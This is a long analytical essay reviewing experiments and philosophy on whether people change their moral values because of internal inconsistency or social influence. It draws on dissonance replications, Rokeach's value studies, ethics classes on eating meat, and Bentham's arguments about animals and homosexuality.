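Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested the standard version of these experiments on a much larger scale. They recruited 4,898 students in 19 countries and kept 3,822 after exclusions. In nearly all the laboratories, students gave their opinion of a possible rise in tuition fees, or of a similarly unwelcome policy, at least a week before the experiment. They disliked it, rating it about 1.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 9.

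Each student read on a computer that a university committee was collecting arguments about higher fees. The experimenter told one group to write only arguments in favour. A second group got the same task, but the experimenter reminded them that they were free to refuse, and they signed a form saying so. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other topics for the committee to look into. According to the theory, the students who had freely chosen to argue for higher fees should have changed their minds most, because they couldn't blame the experimenter for what they had written.

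The reminder made students feel freer to decline (6.50 against 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but the two groups who argued for the policy moved towards it by almost the same amount, 1.00 point with the reminder and 0.97 without. Vaidis and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.02 standard deviations, whereas the experiment they had taken as their model, by Croyle and Cooper (1983), had found a very large effect of 2.40 in a sample of 30 students.

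Students who wrote about other topics moved by only 0.47 points, so arguing for the policy still had a small effect of its own. The students who argued for it also reported feeling more conflicted while they wrote (about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.9) and slightly more uncomfortable. This is decent evidence that people dislike arguing against their own opinions. They disliked it just as much when they had been given little choice, which counts somewhat against the idea that the discomfort depends on feeling responsible.

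It is much less clear that the discomfort changed anyone's mind. Students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments for higher fees. Vaidis and colleagues point out that self-persuasion wouldn't account for the discomfort, but the discomfort could be a side effect. Among those who had freely argued for the policy, students who felt more conflicted favoured it less afterwards. Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm (2018), in *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation*, had found the same pattern in two small studies, of 44 and 106 people. Perhaps people who feel bad about writing such an essay hold more firmly to their original view. Or perhaps those who came to favour the policy felt better for it, and remembered the writing as less unpleasant. Students in the replication answered the questions about feelings after those about fees, so the results fit either explanation.

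Critics objected that the students who got no reminder had still felt moderately free, which might have made them change their minds too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, replied that in nine earlier studies the group with little choice had rated their freedom even higher, and researchers had interpreted those studies as support for the theory. They agree that one failed replication doesn't refute the theory, since there are other kinds of dissonance experiment. But they also reviewed about a hundred earlier studies that used the essay method, which averaged under 17 people per condition. Detecting an effect of typical size would take about 86. Two of the 1996 experiments by Harmon-Jones and colleagues had 10 or 11. I put little weight on the older results, including the ones that seem to favour Festinger's own reading over its rivals.

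We would have learned only a little about values even from a perfect replication, because an opinion on tuition fees is not much like a concern for animals, and an experimenter had created the conflict five minutes earlier.

### Rokeach's experiments with value rankings

From 1966, the social psychologist Milton Rokeach and his colleagues at Michigan State University tried to change people's values by showing them conflicts they already had. He thought people could have such conflicts for years without noticing, and that pointing one out would be enough to start a change.

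Students in his main experiment ranked 18 values, such as freedom, equality and happiness, by importance to themselves. Then they saw how other students at the university had ranked them, with freedom first and equality eleventh. The experimenter commented that students apparently cared much more about their own freedom than about other people's. The participants also saw that supporters of civil rights ranked equality higher than opponents did, and compared these results with their own rankings. On average, they later ranked both equality and freedom higher, and the change lasted more than a year. Months after the session, they were more likely than students in the control group to respond to a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation.

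These are striking results for a session of that kind, but the students had seen a conflict in their own values, found out what their peers valued, and heard an experimenter hint that they were selfish. In terms of v′ = F(s, i, r), Rokeach changed the expected reactions at the same time as the other inputs.

McLellan (1974), in *Feedback of Information as a Determinant of Value Change*, tested which parts of the procedure were needed to change values. He assigned 300 students to the full treatment, to one of three versions that each left something out, or to a control group, and tested their values again four weeks later. Neither the version without the other students' rankings nor the version without the experimenter's comments had a significant effect on the importance students gave to equality or freedom.

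This seems to count against the idea that people respond to conflicts among their own values regardless of what others think. McLellan suggested that the other students' rankings mattered because people need something to compare their own list with before they can tell what it means, which would be less damaging to that idea. Simple conformity is a poor explanation, because the average student ranked equality eleventh, and copying that ranking wouldn't have moved equality up the list. Students might still have wanted to resemble the civil rights supporters, or to show the experimenter that they weren't selfish.

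Paris (1980), in *Group Influence and Cognitive Consistency as Determinants of Value Change*, tested the two explanations against each other and got nearly the opposite result. Some participants learned of a conflict between their own values and their idea of themselves, but nothing about anyone else. Others saw only the rankings of a group they might identify with. Another group went through a near-copy of Rokeach's original procedure. Only the first treatment raised participants' ranking of equality significantly more than no treatment did. The objector would predict this, but the participants' behaviour didn't differ significantly, and with four treatments to compare, one positive result could easily be luck. The near-copy also failed. Paris's one success is hard to explain if McLellan is right that people need to see others' rankings.

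There is also some doubt about whether inconsistency moved the students. In a 1972 thesis, Brown changed the wording of the message. When he replaced "freedom" with "happiness", students still ranked equality higher over the next six weeks, but their attitude to civil rights didn't improve. When he replaced "civil rights" as well, nothing changed. If inconsistency alone explained the changes, the topic shouldn't have mattered so much. Brown suspected that mentioning civil rights had made the students feel selfish.

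Rokeach could have accepted some of this. Unlike Festinger, he defined dissonance as a clash between a person's self and how the person sees his or her own behaviour in a situation, so what matters is whether people end up dissatisfied with themselves. But a student who feels ashamed of being selfish may be ashamed of how that looks to someone else. Later users of the method made the comparison with other people even more explicit. In *Value Self-Confrontation as a Method to Aid in Weight Loss*, Schwartz and Inbar-Saban (1988) told some of their 87 overweight participants that people who succeed in losing weight, unlike those who fail, value wisdom more than happiness. This group lost more weight than the others. They may have succeeded because they saw a conflict in their own values, or because they wanted to be like the people who succeed.

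A new ranking is also hard to interpret. Bardi and Goodwin define value change as a change, even a temporary one, in how people rate or rank a value on a questionnaire. A student who moves equality from eleventh place to eighth has to move something else down, and her values may conflict as much as they did before.

### Does the trait exist?

Rokeach and Festinger both described what people in general do, while the objector's claim was about differences between people. There must be some such differences, since reports of feeling conflicted varied widely within each group in the replication. But a student could feel very conflicted one afternoon because she cares a lot about fees. If being bothered by value conflicts is a trait, the same people should be unusually bothered by quite different conflicts, months apart, including ones that nobody else knows about.

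The objector likened the trait to the need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking. John Cacioppo and Richard Petty measured this in *The Need for Cognition* (1982) by asking people whether they agreed with statements about, for example, the pleasure of finding new solutions to problems. People with high scores pay more attention to the quality of an argument. This would help someone find conflicts among her values, but enjoying thought is different from being upset by those conflicts. A keen chess player may score very high and still not be bothered by conflicts among his values. Cohen, Stotland and Wolfe had used the term in 1955 for something closer to the objector's idea. They described a need to organise experience in a meaningful and integrated way, and the tension people feel when this need goes unmet.

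The Preference for Consistency scale, which Robert Cialdini and colleagues published in 1995, is closer in content. Some of its statements are about private discomfort, such as unease at holding two inconsistent beliefs, while others are about wanting to appear consistent or wanting friends to be predictable. Researchers usually combine the answers into one score, so someone who fears being called a hypocrite could get the same score as someone who is privately troubled by a contradiction. This is a serious flaw for the present question, because the two accounts of reflection disagree about the difference between these two motives.

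Cialdini and colleagues found that people with high scores showed the classic effects of consistency, including the dissonance effect in the essay experiment, and that people with low scores didn't. If that were right, it would be good evidence that only some people care much about consistency. The failed replication casts doubt on it but doesn't rule it out, because an average near zero could hide a real effect in a minority. If a fifth of the students were sensitive and the rest unaffected, free choice could have moved the sensitive ones by as much as 0.2 to 0.55 standard deviations, depending on the measure, based on the upper ends of the confidence intervals that Vaidis and colleagues report. Nobody can check this with the replication's data, because the students didn't fill in the scale. They did answer questions about how far they define themselves through their relationships with others,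 and *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* is meant to test whether these answers, or the culture students live in, make a difference to the effect. The smaller experiments on the wish for consistency can't settle the question either. According to Sleegers and colleagues, the two by Bator and Cialdini (2006) had about 31 and 11 people per condition.

*The Self-Importance of Moral Identity* (Karl Aquino and Americus Reed, 2002) measures private and public moral concern separately. Participants read a list of nine traits, such as caring, fair and honest, and rated how much being that sort of person mattered to their sense of who they were. They also rated how far they expressed these traits outwardly, for instance through their clothes or hobbies. Both parts of the scale predicted how much volunteering people reported, but the private part better predicted whether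 students actually gave food to a charity drive. This suggests that private moral concern can have effects that public concern doesn't. But the scale doesn't measure whether people are bothered by conflicts among their values, since someone may care deeply about being kind and never notice that she is kind to dogs but not to pigs. Nearly everybody also admires all nine traits, so the scale can't identify people whose private standards differ from their neighbours'.

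McLellan looked for differences in how people responded to Rokeach's procedure. He sorted his students by the maturity of their moral reasoning, using an interview devised by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. The students who reasoned at the highest level had the most stable values, but there was little sign that students at different levels responded differently to the treatments. Reasoning well about moral problems is probably different from being bothered by conflicts among one's own values, so this result is only weak evidence against the trait.

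None of these studies isolates how much people are bothered by conflicts among their own values. A better study would first give people a questionnaire about private conflicts only, then repeat it some months later to check that their answers are stable. Researchers would then show everyone a conflict among their own values. Half would expect to discuss their conclusions with people who reject the obvious solution, and half would expect no discussion. If the trait is real and independent of social influence, people with high scores should change their views more than people with low scores, and expecting a discussion should have little effect on the high scorers. If it affects their conclusions as much as everyone else's, the questionnaire only measures how much people worry.

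### The meat paradox and the problem of direction

Even people badly bothered by a conflict can relieve the discomfort in more than one way. In the essay experiments, students had already written the essay, so those who wanted to be consistent could only change their opinion. A moral reformer instead changes what she does, or what she thinks others should do, to fit something she values.

Research on meat suggests that the reformer's solution isn't the usual one. Many people care about animals and also eat them, which psychologists call the meat paradox. In a 2010 study, Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave people either dried beef or dried nuts and then asked for their views on animals. Those who had eaten the beef felt less obligation to show moral concern for animals in general, and gave a cow a lower moral status. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues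 found that people attribute less of a mind to animals they consider suitable for eating. Meat eaters also attributed less of a mind to food animals after a reminder that meat production makes animals suffer. People who expected to eat meat soon attributed less of a mind to animals than people who expected to eat something else, and felt better for doing so.

So discomfort with a conflict can make people less concerned about animals. The discomfort may explain why the dog owner keeps returning to the subject, but it doesn't yet explain why she gives up pork instead of deciding that pigs are stupid.

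One reply is that easy solutions tend to create new conflicts. Suppose someone who eats pork decides that pigs don't feel much. She has read that pigs are about as clever as dogs, and she is sure that her dog feels a great deal, so her beliefs about the two animals now clash. Most people won't notice, or won't mind. But someone unusually sensitive to such conflicts will feel uncomfortable again, and will have to look for a solution that fits with everything else she believes. If this is right, the most sensitive people should be the worst at denying that animals have minds, at least once they know some facts about animals. They might still eat pork with a clear conscience if they find that they care less about dogs than they had thought.

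I find this reply fairly convincing, though it depends on her having accurate facts. A sensitive person in a society that knew nothing about pigs could settle on views that are consistent but wrong.

The reply also doesn't address the possibility that the people around us influence which solution feels right. In Festinger's theory, people tend to change whichever cognition resists least, and a low opinion of pigs is easy to adopt when everyone at lunch shares it. In that case, a conflict between values would start some people thinking, as the objector says, but their social surroundings would determine where most of them stop, as 1a3orn says. The experiments on meat don't test this, because they changed what people were about to eat but not whom they were eating with. They also had far fewer participants than the replication, and because they measured opinions within a single session, they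 can't show whether a low opinion of cows lasts beyond it.

### Is the wish for consistency a wish for status?

Byrnes gives a reason to doubt that the trait could be independent of other people. He argues that people's desires about their own desires are simpler and more coherent than the desires themselves because they come from fewer sources. Ordinary desires come from hundreds, such as hunger, sex and laziness, while desires about desires come disproportionately from the drive for social status. This idea is closely related to Approval Reward. Byrnes also agrees with the blogger Scott Alexander's account of people who intend to study Swahili but never do, because the thought of studying it is rewarding and the studying isn't.

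If Byrnes is right, a woman who hates to catch herself in a contradiction may hate it because people despise hypocrites. Her apparent sensitivity to conflicts among her values would then be an unusually strong awareness of how she looks to others, and the trait the objector points to would be a social one.

Byrnes's own example shows that this wouldn't quite settle the matter. He thinks his social drives and the situations he has been in led him to believe that acting with integrity is good. But he says that the desire is now part of him, and that he feels some motivation to act on it even when he knows he won't get caught. A dislike of contradiction could have developed the same way. Byrnes would presumably add that imagined approval has to keep rewarding this dislike, but the people a woman imagines may admire her consistency whatever she decides about pigs.

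The discomfort might also have a non-social source. *Truth, control, and value motivations* (Cornwell, Franks and Higgins, 2014) argues that humans and other animals have a motive to establish what is real, separate from the desire to gain pleasure and avoid pain. A creature with this motive could dislike contradictory beliefs because at least one of them must be wrong. This would explain discomfort about pigs' intelligence better than discomfort about pigs and fathers, since two values can conflict without either being false.

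The status explanation also has a weakness. A drive for status needn't produce a coherent set of wishes, because most people want to impress several groups who admire different things. This makes the explanation testable. Suppose the dog owner's friends are vegetarians and her parents keep pigs. If her discomfort is about status, it should be worst when she is with both groups together, and ease when she sees them separately and can agree with each. If she has the trait that the objector described, seeing them separately would not help, because contradicting herself would bother her even if nobody else ever found out.

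## Whether noticing an inconsistency changes moral views

If people form their values from a drive to resolve value conflicts, those who notice a conflict among their moral judgments must fairly often revise one of them, and must do so because of the conflict itself, regardless of who pointed it out. Discomfort with inconsistency is not enough, because someone who hates contradicting herself may always explain the contradiction away and never change her mind.

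The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar proposed in 2012 that much moral change happens through moral consistency reasoning, in which a person compares two cases she judges differently and changes one of the judgments if she can find no relevant difference between them. In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, Paulo (2019) applies this reasoning to two cases from the philosopher Peter Singer. In the first, a passer-by could save a child drowning in a pond at the cost of a new suit. In the second, the same man could feed a starving child in a distant country with money he spends on luxuries.

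1. He has a quick intuitive response to each case. He must save the drowning child, but he has no duty to feed the starving one.
2. He notices that the cases are similar and his responses aren't. He suggests a difference to himself, for instance that the pond is nearby, and checks whether distance matters to him intuitively.
3. If it doesn't, the inconsistency starts to feel bad, and he wants to get rid of it.
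4. He either revises the response that seems less secure, which Singer expected to be the one about famine, or thinks of another difference. Perhaps he is the only person who can save the drowning child, while thousands of people could feed the starving one.
5. If he has thought of another difference, he tests it on a new case. Singer imagined other people standing round the pond and doing nothing. If the man still thinks he must wade in, the presence of other possible helpers can't be what justified his two responses, and he goes back to the first step.

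Campbell and Kumar call responses like his original ones practically inconsistent, meaning that they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same case. His responses don't logically contradict each other, because they are about different children.

Other people can influence this process, most obviously at the second step. Campbell's example is a Norwegian family in the Second World War who found Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, half dead at their door. The mother wanted to give him up because the Nazis would kill them all if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if Marius were the one on the run. She could see no relevant difference, and the family hid Jan. Paulo points out that the question worked because they thought of Jan as one of their own. A family that distinguished more sharply between its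 own people and outsiders might have found a relevant difference at once and been consistent in handing him over. Marius was also sitting in front of his mother when he asked, so she may have been responding to her son as much as to the comparison.

Campbell and Kumar give both a private and a social reason for wanting to be consistent. People want to feel that they have integrity, and they don't want others to think them unreliable. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* illustrates the social reason by comparing morals with food. Nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but a person who calls capital punishment immoral on Monday and acceptable on Tuesday can expect criticism unless she has a good reason.

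### Reflective equilibrium and Singer's escalator

Many philosophers also want principles that explain their judgments about cases. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls called the state in which the two fit together "reflective equilibrium". A person reaches it by going back and forth between her principles, her judgments about particular cases and her other beliefs, adjusting any of them until they agree. Suppose she thinks that doctors should always save as many lives as possible, but then realises that this would allow a surgeon to kill one healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. She can qualify the principle or decide that the surgeon would be right.

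The requirement that everything fit together doesn't determine which she should do. So two people who follow the method with equal care can end up with different views if they started with different convictions or different degrees of confidence in them.

Singer thinks that reasoning has a more definite direction. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he compares starting to reason with stepping onto an escalator, since we can't know in advance where it will take us. People who live in groups have to defend their conduct to one another. A man who wants a larger share of the food has to offer a reason the others could accept, so he can't treat his interests as more important than theirs merely because they are his. But then he can ask why his group's interests should matter more than another group's. "Because it's our group" looks like the kind of reason he has already rejected. The reasoning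 he learned in order to get on with his own group has led him to a conclusion they may not like.

On Singer's view, other people make us start reasoning but don't determine what we conclude. But the argument has a gap, because the man could say that everyone is entitled to favour their own group, including the people across the river. This treats all groups alike, so he can keep favouring his own without being inconsistent. Experiments could test whether people usually respond this way.

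### One counterexample, or a list of reasons

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested whether the case of the surgeon changes people's minds about the principle. They asked 195 people on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to judge six short stories. The last story was about the surgeon for one group and had nothing to do with morality for the other. Participants then used a slider, scored from 0 to 100, to show how far they agreed that in matters of life and death we should always do whatever is necessary to save the most lives.

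People who had just judged the surgeon agreed less. Among the 67 participants who came back about six hours later, the groups differed by 0.79 standard deviations at first and still differed by 0.59 when they returned.

A second experiment began with 373 people and ended with 117. Horne and colleagues didn't ask some of them about the principle until hours after they had read the stories. If we randomly picked one of these people who had read about the surgeon and one who hadn't, the one who hadn't would agree more with the principle about 67 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The figure was about 80 per cent for participants who had also rated the principle straight after reading. So at least some people seem to have revised their view without anyone prompting them to.

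Roughly two thirds of the participants in each experiment did not return. Horne and colleagues found that those who returned had given similar first ratings to those who dropped out, but they could not make this comparison for participants who gave no first rating. They also acknowledge that some participants may not have taken "whatever means necessary" to include killing an innocent person. If so, those participants learned from the story what the sentence meant, and their values may have stayed the same.

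The experiment controls well for direct social influence. Participants answered alone, nobody argued with them or told them what others thought, and the unrelated stories disguised the purpose. But they moved towards a view that nearly everyone would approve of. Few people would want their friends to think they favour killing patients for their organs, so someone imagining how others would judge them would also have moved away from the principle.

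A better test would use an argument for something unpopular. *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, by Kumar and May, describes one from 2012, in which people read that our automatic aversion to incest is a product of evolution and a poor guide to what is wrong. After reading this, participants found sex between consenting adult siblings more acceptable, a view that few people would probably approve of. Still, participants could guess that the argument's writer accepted it, and they may have thought the researchers did too, which could have influenced their answers. Royzman's students seem to have given way to their interviewer for much the same reason.

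Kumar and Campbell rely mostly on studies of runaway trolleys. Most people think it is permissible to pull a lever that diverts a trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push a large man off a bridge to stop the trolley. People who judge the push first judge the lever more harshly, perhaps because they have noticed that both actions kill one person to save five. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, are unconvinced. In the study they discuss most closely, the shift was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and other psychologists have explained such shifts without appealing to consistency. Professional philosophers are prone to them too, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*. Even if Kumar and Campbell's explanation is correct, it doesn't reflect very well on moral reasoning, because a person's view of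 the lever then depends partly on which story she read first.

Reasons alone seem to change moral views less. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in a moral dilemma. They then looked at reasons for their choice, reasons against it, or both, and chose again. Few switched, even when they saw only the opposing reasons.

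Horne and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people are good at dismissing outside evidence but find it harder to dismiss a conflict among their own beliefs. This may be right, but the two studies also measured different things. A fall in agreement with a principle from 80 to 60 would count as a change of mind in the first study, while only switching sides would count in the second. Stanley's participants had also given the researchers an answer before they saw the reasons, so anyone who wanted to be consistent, or just to look consistent, had some motive to stick to that answer.

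Reflection can also make people more attached to familiar rules. In a study by Ng, Luke and Gawronski, covered in PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, so some may have reminded themselves of what others expect, while others may have worked out why a norm matters.

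### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

Giving up meat is harder than changing one's opinion of an imaginary surgeon. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer measured whether students did so, using 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, about half the students studied the ethics of eating meat, and the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity.

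The first group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues from the principle that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason. They could also watch an eleven-minute film of factory farm footage, and they discussed the argument in a small class for 50 minutes. About a week later, 1,032 students properly completed an anonymous questionnaire. In the first group, 43 per cent agreed that eating meat from factory farms is unethical, compared with 29 per cent in the charity group.

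Schwitzgebel and colleagues also obtained 13,642 receipts from campus restaurants, for 495 of the students. Before the class, 52 per cent of the meat group's purchases of $4.99 or more contained meat. Afterwards 45 per cent did, a fall of about one-seventh, while the charity group stayed at 52 per cent. The students can't have changed their purchases to impress the researchers, who didn't plan to use the receipts when they designed the study. An attempt to measure food choices with $10 vouchers found no effect, but few students used the vouchers.

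Singer, a famous advocate of vegetarianism, had expected the class to work. Schwitzgebel had predicted that it would make no detectable difference to what students bought, so the result is more credible than if everyone involved had hoped for it.

It is much less clear that the argument was responsible. Graduate students led the discussions and chose which topic to teach. All of those who taught the meat classes were vegetarians and knew what the study was testing, and some told their students what they ate. A student might have bought the bean burrito because Rachels had convinced her, because the film had upset her, or because she liked her teacher and wanted to be more like him. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching had the effect.

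But some of the social pressure in these classes ran against Rachels's view, since most of the students, if the charity group is any guide, began by disagreeing with him. A student who was only predicting how her classmates would react had little reason to adopt his view, at least before the discussion began. The social explanation therefore requires one vegetarian teacher to have had more influence than some two dozen other students. That could be true, since students admire some of their teachers and the teacher has most of the authority in the room, but it makes the explanation more specific and so easier to test.

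*Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a follow-up in which 730 students in three classes read the same article and discussed it for 50 minutes. Half of them also watched a film with factory-farm footage. According to a summary by Faunalytics, students came to think worse of factory farming, pledged to eat more plant-based food, and bought less meat in the dining halls. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke. But the two halves differed in whether they saw the film, and every student encountered the argument alongside a teacher and classmates, so the follow-up can't separate the argument's effect from the influence of those people either.

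Some experiments on charitable giving come closer to separating the effect of an argument from social pressure. Kumar and May describe several in which people read a philosophical argument for helping the global poor, something irrelevant, or nothing, and then decided how much of a possible bonus to give away. Those who read the argument gave slightly more, though they had no classmates or teacher to impress. But most people already admire generosity, so any audience they imagined would also have favored giving.

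Little is known about how long such changes last. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior* reports that students in the first meat study showed no sign of returning to their old habits during the two months covered by the data. Rehren and Blunden knew of no studies that had followed the same people long enough to show whether moral views changed by reasoning typically stay changed. They allow that many small changes could add up to a large one over the years, but only if people reason about morality fairly often and each change persists. They found no good evidence for either condition.

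People's moral judgments also change without any intervention. Rehren (2020) compared how stable several kinds of moral judgment were over time and found that reasons couldn't easily explain the changes. A long study would therefore need a control group that never saw the argument, to measure how much judgments change without it.

### Do ethics professors behave better?

If moral reasoning regularly changed people's values, we might expect to see the effect in professional ethicists. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust tested this in a series of studies. According to Kumar and May's summary, ethicists were no more likely than comparable people to vote, return library books, answer students' emails, give to charity or behave politely at conferences. In one survey, most philosophers didn't rate the ethicists they knew as morally better than other colleagues.

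Kumar and May reply that few ethicists study the ethics of library books. Many work on public policy questions, such as abortion and the death penalty, and their reasoning might well have changed their views on those. People who choose to become ethicists may also differ from other academics to begin with, so comparing the two groups can't show how ethicists would have behaved without their training.

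Eating meat is a fairer test, because philosophers have argued about it for decades. Schwitzgebel and Rust found that philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to say that eating meat is morally bad, but reported eating it at about the same rate. Kumar and May count meat as the one exception to the general pattern, so this finding may not be secure. If it is right, many of these professors have eaten meat for years while believing it is wrong, and their training in spotting inconsistencies doesn't seem to have made the conflict unbearable.

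The social account explains why philosophers might accept an argument against eating meat and still eat it. Their colleagues admire them for following an argument to an awkward conclusion, but don't expect them to give up meat. Schwitzgebel has suggested that most people aim to be about as morally good as their peers, and not much better. A simpler explanation is that the philosophers like meat. The comparison between professors doesn't favour either explanation, because nobody varied what their colleagues expected of them.

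### How to separate the argument from the company

Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church in Kansas, which is notorious for picketing military funerals with signs denouncing homosexuality. She left in 2012, after long exchanges on Twitter with people who patiently pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. Kumar and May relate her own account, in which these people's friendliness made her willing to listen, but she might never have changed her mind without their arguments. By the time she left, she had both good arguments against the church and new friends who rejected its teaching, so it is very hard to tell from her story what effect either would have had alone.

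News about other people can change what someone eats without any argument. In a study that Kumar and May describe, customers queuing at a café at Stanford University read either that 30 per cent of Americans make an effort to eat less meat, or that 30 per cent are starting to. Those who read about the apparent trend ordered slightly more meals without meat. They might have been conforming, or they might have concluded that meatless meals had become better. Kumar and May think that treating other people's behaviour as evidence is a form of reasoning, but admit that it is often unclear whether people are doing this or just conforming.

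An experiment that separated these influences would start by asking people, online and anonymously, whether it is wrong to kill dogs for food, whether it is wrong to kill pigs for food, and which differences between the two animals matter. Some weeks later, half would read an argument that the two cases are alike, and half would read an irrelevant text of the same length. Separately, half would learn that most people in an earlier group had decided that eating pork is wrong, and half that most people in another group had decided it is fine. Finally, half would answer again in private, and half would expect the others in their group to see their named answers. Comparing private and public answers matters because a majority's opinion is also evidence, as with Asch's lines. If the majority sways people much more when their answers are public, they are probably worried about reactions.

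If people are driven to resolve value conflicts, the argument should change their minds even in private and even when the majority is against it. It should also work mainly on those who had said that killing dogs is wrong. If people instead base their conclusions on how they expect others to react, the argument should work mainly when the majority already agrees with it.

The sample would have to be large. If the argument moved opinion as much as the first meat class did, from 29 to 43 per cent, an experiment with about 180 people in each of two groups would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. Detecting that the effect disappears when the majority disagrees would take about 370 people in each of four groups, or nearly 1,500 in all. That is slightly more than the number of students in the first meat study, and far more than the number who finished either of Horne and colleagues'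 experiments.

None of these studies varied the argument and the majority's view independently. Horne and colleagues varied the conflict but didn't tell people what others thought. The Zoom experimenters varied the strangers' answers but gave nobody an argument. Schwitzgebel and colleagues said they planned to test whether teachers' own attitudes influence their students. That would remove one of the main doubts about the meat classes, but classmates could still influence one another.

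## Bentham on animals and on homosexuality

We can't test whether Jeremy Bentham would have reached the same conclusions with different friends. But he wrote out his reasons at length, and University College London holds 198 boxes of his papers, according to AIM25's archive catalogue *Bentham (Jeremy) Papers*. He also published his view of animals but hid his view of homosexuality, so we can compare a conclusion that might win him approval with one that could hardly win him any.

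In the late 1770s Bentham was drafting a penal code, and he wanted to justify every prohibition in it by the principle of utility. On this principle, only pleasure is good in itself, only pain is bad in itself, and people should do whatever produces the most happiness. An act should be a crime only if it causes what Bentham called mischief. Primary mischief is the harm to the victim and those close to the victim. Secondary mischief consists of alarm, which is the fear other people feel when they hear of the act, and danger, which is the real chance that they will suffer too. Even an act that causes mischief should stay legal if punishing it would cause more pain than it prevented.

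### The footnote on animals

Bentham's best-known remarks on animals are in a footnote to chapter 17 of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. A printer had set most of the book by 1780, but Bentham published it only in 1789. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Pain is bad whoever feels it, and animals feel pain.
2. The law protects people from tormentors and leaves animals to them. This happened because people made laws out of fear of one another, and animals had no way to make use of such fear. That explains the difference in treatment but doesn't justify it.
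3. The number of an animal's legs, the hairiness of its skin and the shape of its tailbone don't justify it either.
4. Nor does the animal's lack of reason or speech. A grown horse or dog is more rational than a baby a month old, and nobody thinks we may torment babies.
5. Even if horses were less rational than babies, this wouldn't matter, because a creature doesn't need to reason in order to suffer.
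6. So the law should forbid people to torment animals.

The last lines, which Animal Rights Library's *A Utilitarian View* reprints, end with the famous question "Can they suffer?"

Bentham wrote that the law in many countries had treated slaves exactly as English law still treated animals. The French, he added, had already discovered that black skin is no reason to leave a human being at the mercy of a tormentor, and people might one day see that having four legs is no reason either. This is the moral consistency reasoning that Campbell and Kumar describe, and it would not persuade a reader who sees nothing wrong with tormenting slaves. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Can They Suffer?* (2022) challenges readers either to accept that all who can suffer deserve equal consideration or to name a difference between all humans and all other animals that makes it acceptable to inflict suffering only on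 the animals.

Bentham did not object to eating meat. He argued that animals don't spend years dreading death and that a butcher can kill them faster than nature would. In his view, we are better off for eating them, and they are "never the worse for being dead". His draft law on cruelty forbade people to hurt any animal wantonly, including fish and insects. But it allowed people to use animals for food, medicine, work and experiments, to punish them moderately, and to defend themselves against them.

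Bentham's argument about killing cows conflicts with his own theory. If pleasure is good, a cow that would have lived pleasantly for another ten years loses a lot when a farmer kills it, even if it never expected to die. Bentham counted lost future benefits elsewhere, for example when he said that it could be a crime to stop someone from coming into property. He probably left them out here by honest mistake, not to avoid offending people who ate meat, because he made the same mistake about people, where he had no meat-eating to defend. In the draft on cruelty he explained that murder is the worst crime against man because of the terror it strikes into others, and he left out the life that the victim loses.

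### The essay on paederasty

In about 1785 Bentham wrote a much longer piece on sex between men, which the *Journal of Homosexuality* first published in 1978 as *Offences Against One's Self*. Louis Crompton, who edited the piece, calls it the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England. England continued to hang men for sodomy for another fifty years after Bentham wrote it.

Bentham applied his usual test to homosexual sex, asking whether it harmed anyone. He argued that neither partner suffers, because both are willing. If one is unwilling, he wrote, the act is a kind of rape and a different offence. Nobody else has reason to be afraid, because only those who choose to take part are involved. The only possible danger is that others will follow the example, but they would be copying something harmless.

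He then went through the harms other writers had alleged. William Blackstone, the leading authority on English law, had classed sodomy among offences against people's security. Bentham complained that Blackstone didn't say whose security it threatened, and that English lawyers didn't distinguish consensual acts from forced ones.

Montesquieu had suggested that sex between males weakens men. Bentham knew of no physiological reason to think so, and looked to history for evidence. The practice was common among the ancient Greeks and Romans, who had a reputation for being stronger and braver than any modern nation. Montesquieu seemed to think that the passive partner suffered most, but Bentham noted that Julius Caesar had taken that role with the King of Bithynia in his youth and was still considered brave.

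Voltaire had written that sodomy would destroy mankind if it were general. Bentham replied that less than a hundredth of men's sexual activity would maintain the population, and that population depends on the food supply anyway. Greece had so many people that it repeatedly had to send some abroad. Celibacy, however, would end the human race if everyone practised it. Bentham therefore wrote that if concern for population justified burning men for sodomy, monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire.

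Bentham took the charge that homosexuality robs women of lovers and husbands more seriously. He wrote that women's interests count exactly as much as men's, and that any real loss to them would be ample reason to want to restrain it. In Tahiti, where he believed women were free to take lovers, each man who preferred men would be a loss to them. In Europe, public opinion already stopped unmarried women from taking lovers, so the only women to lose out would be those who failed to find a husband as a result. He thought there would be few of them, since men also marry for children, company and family alliances.

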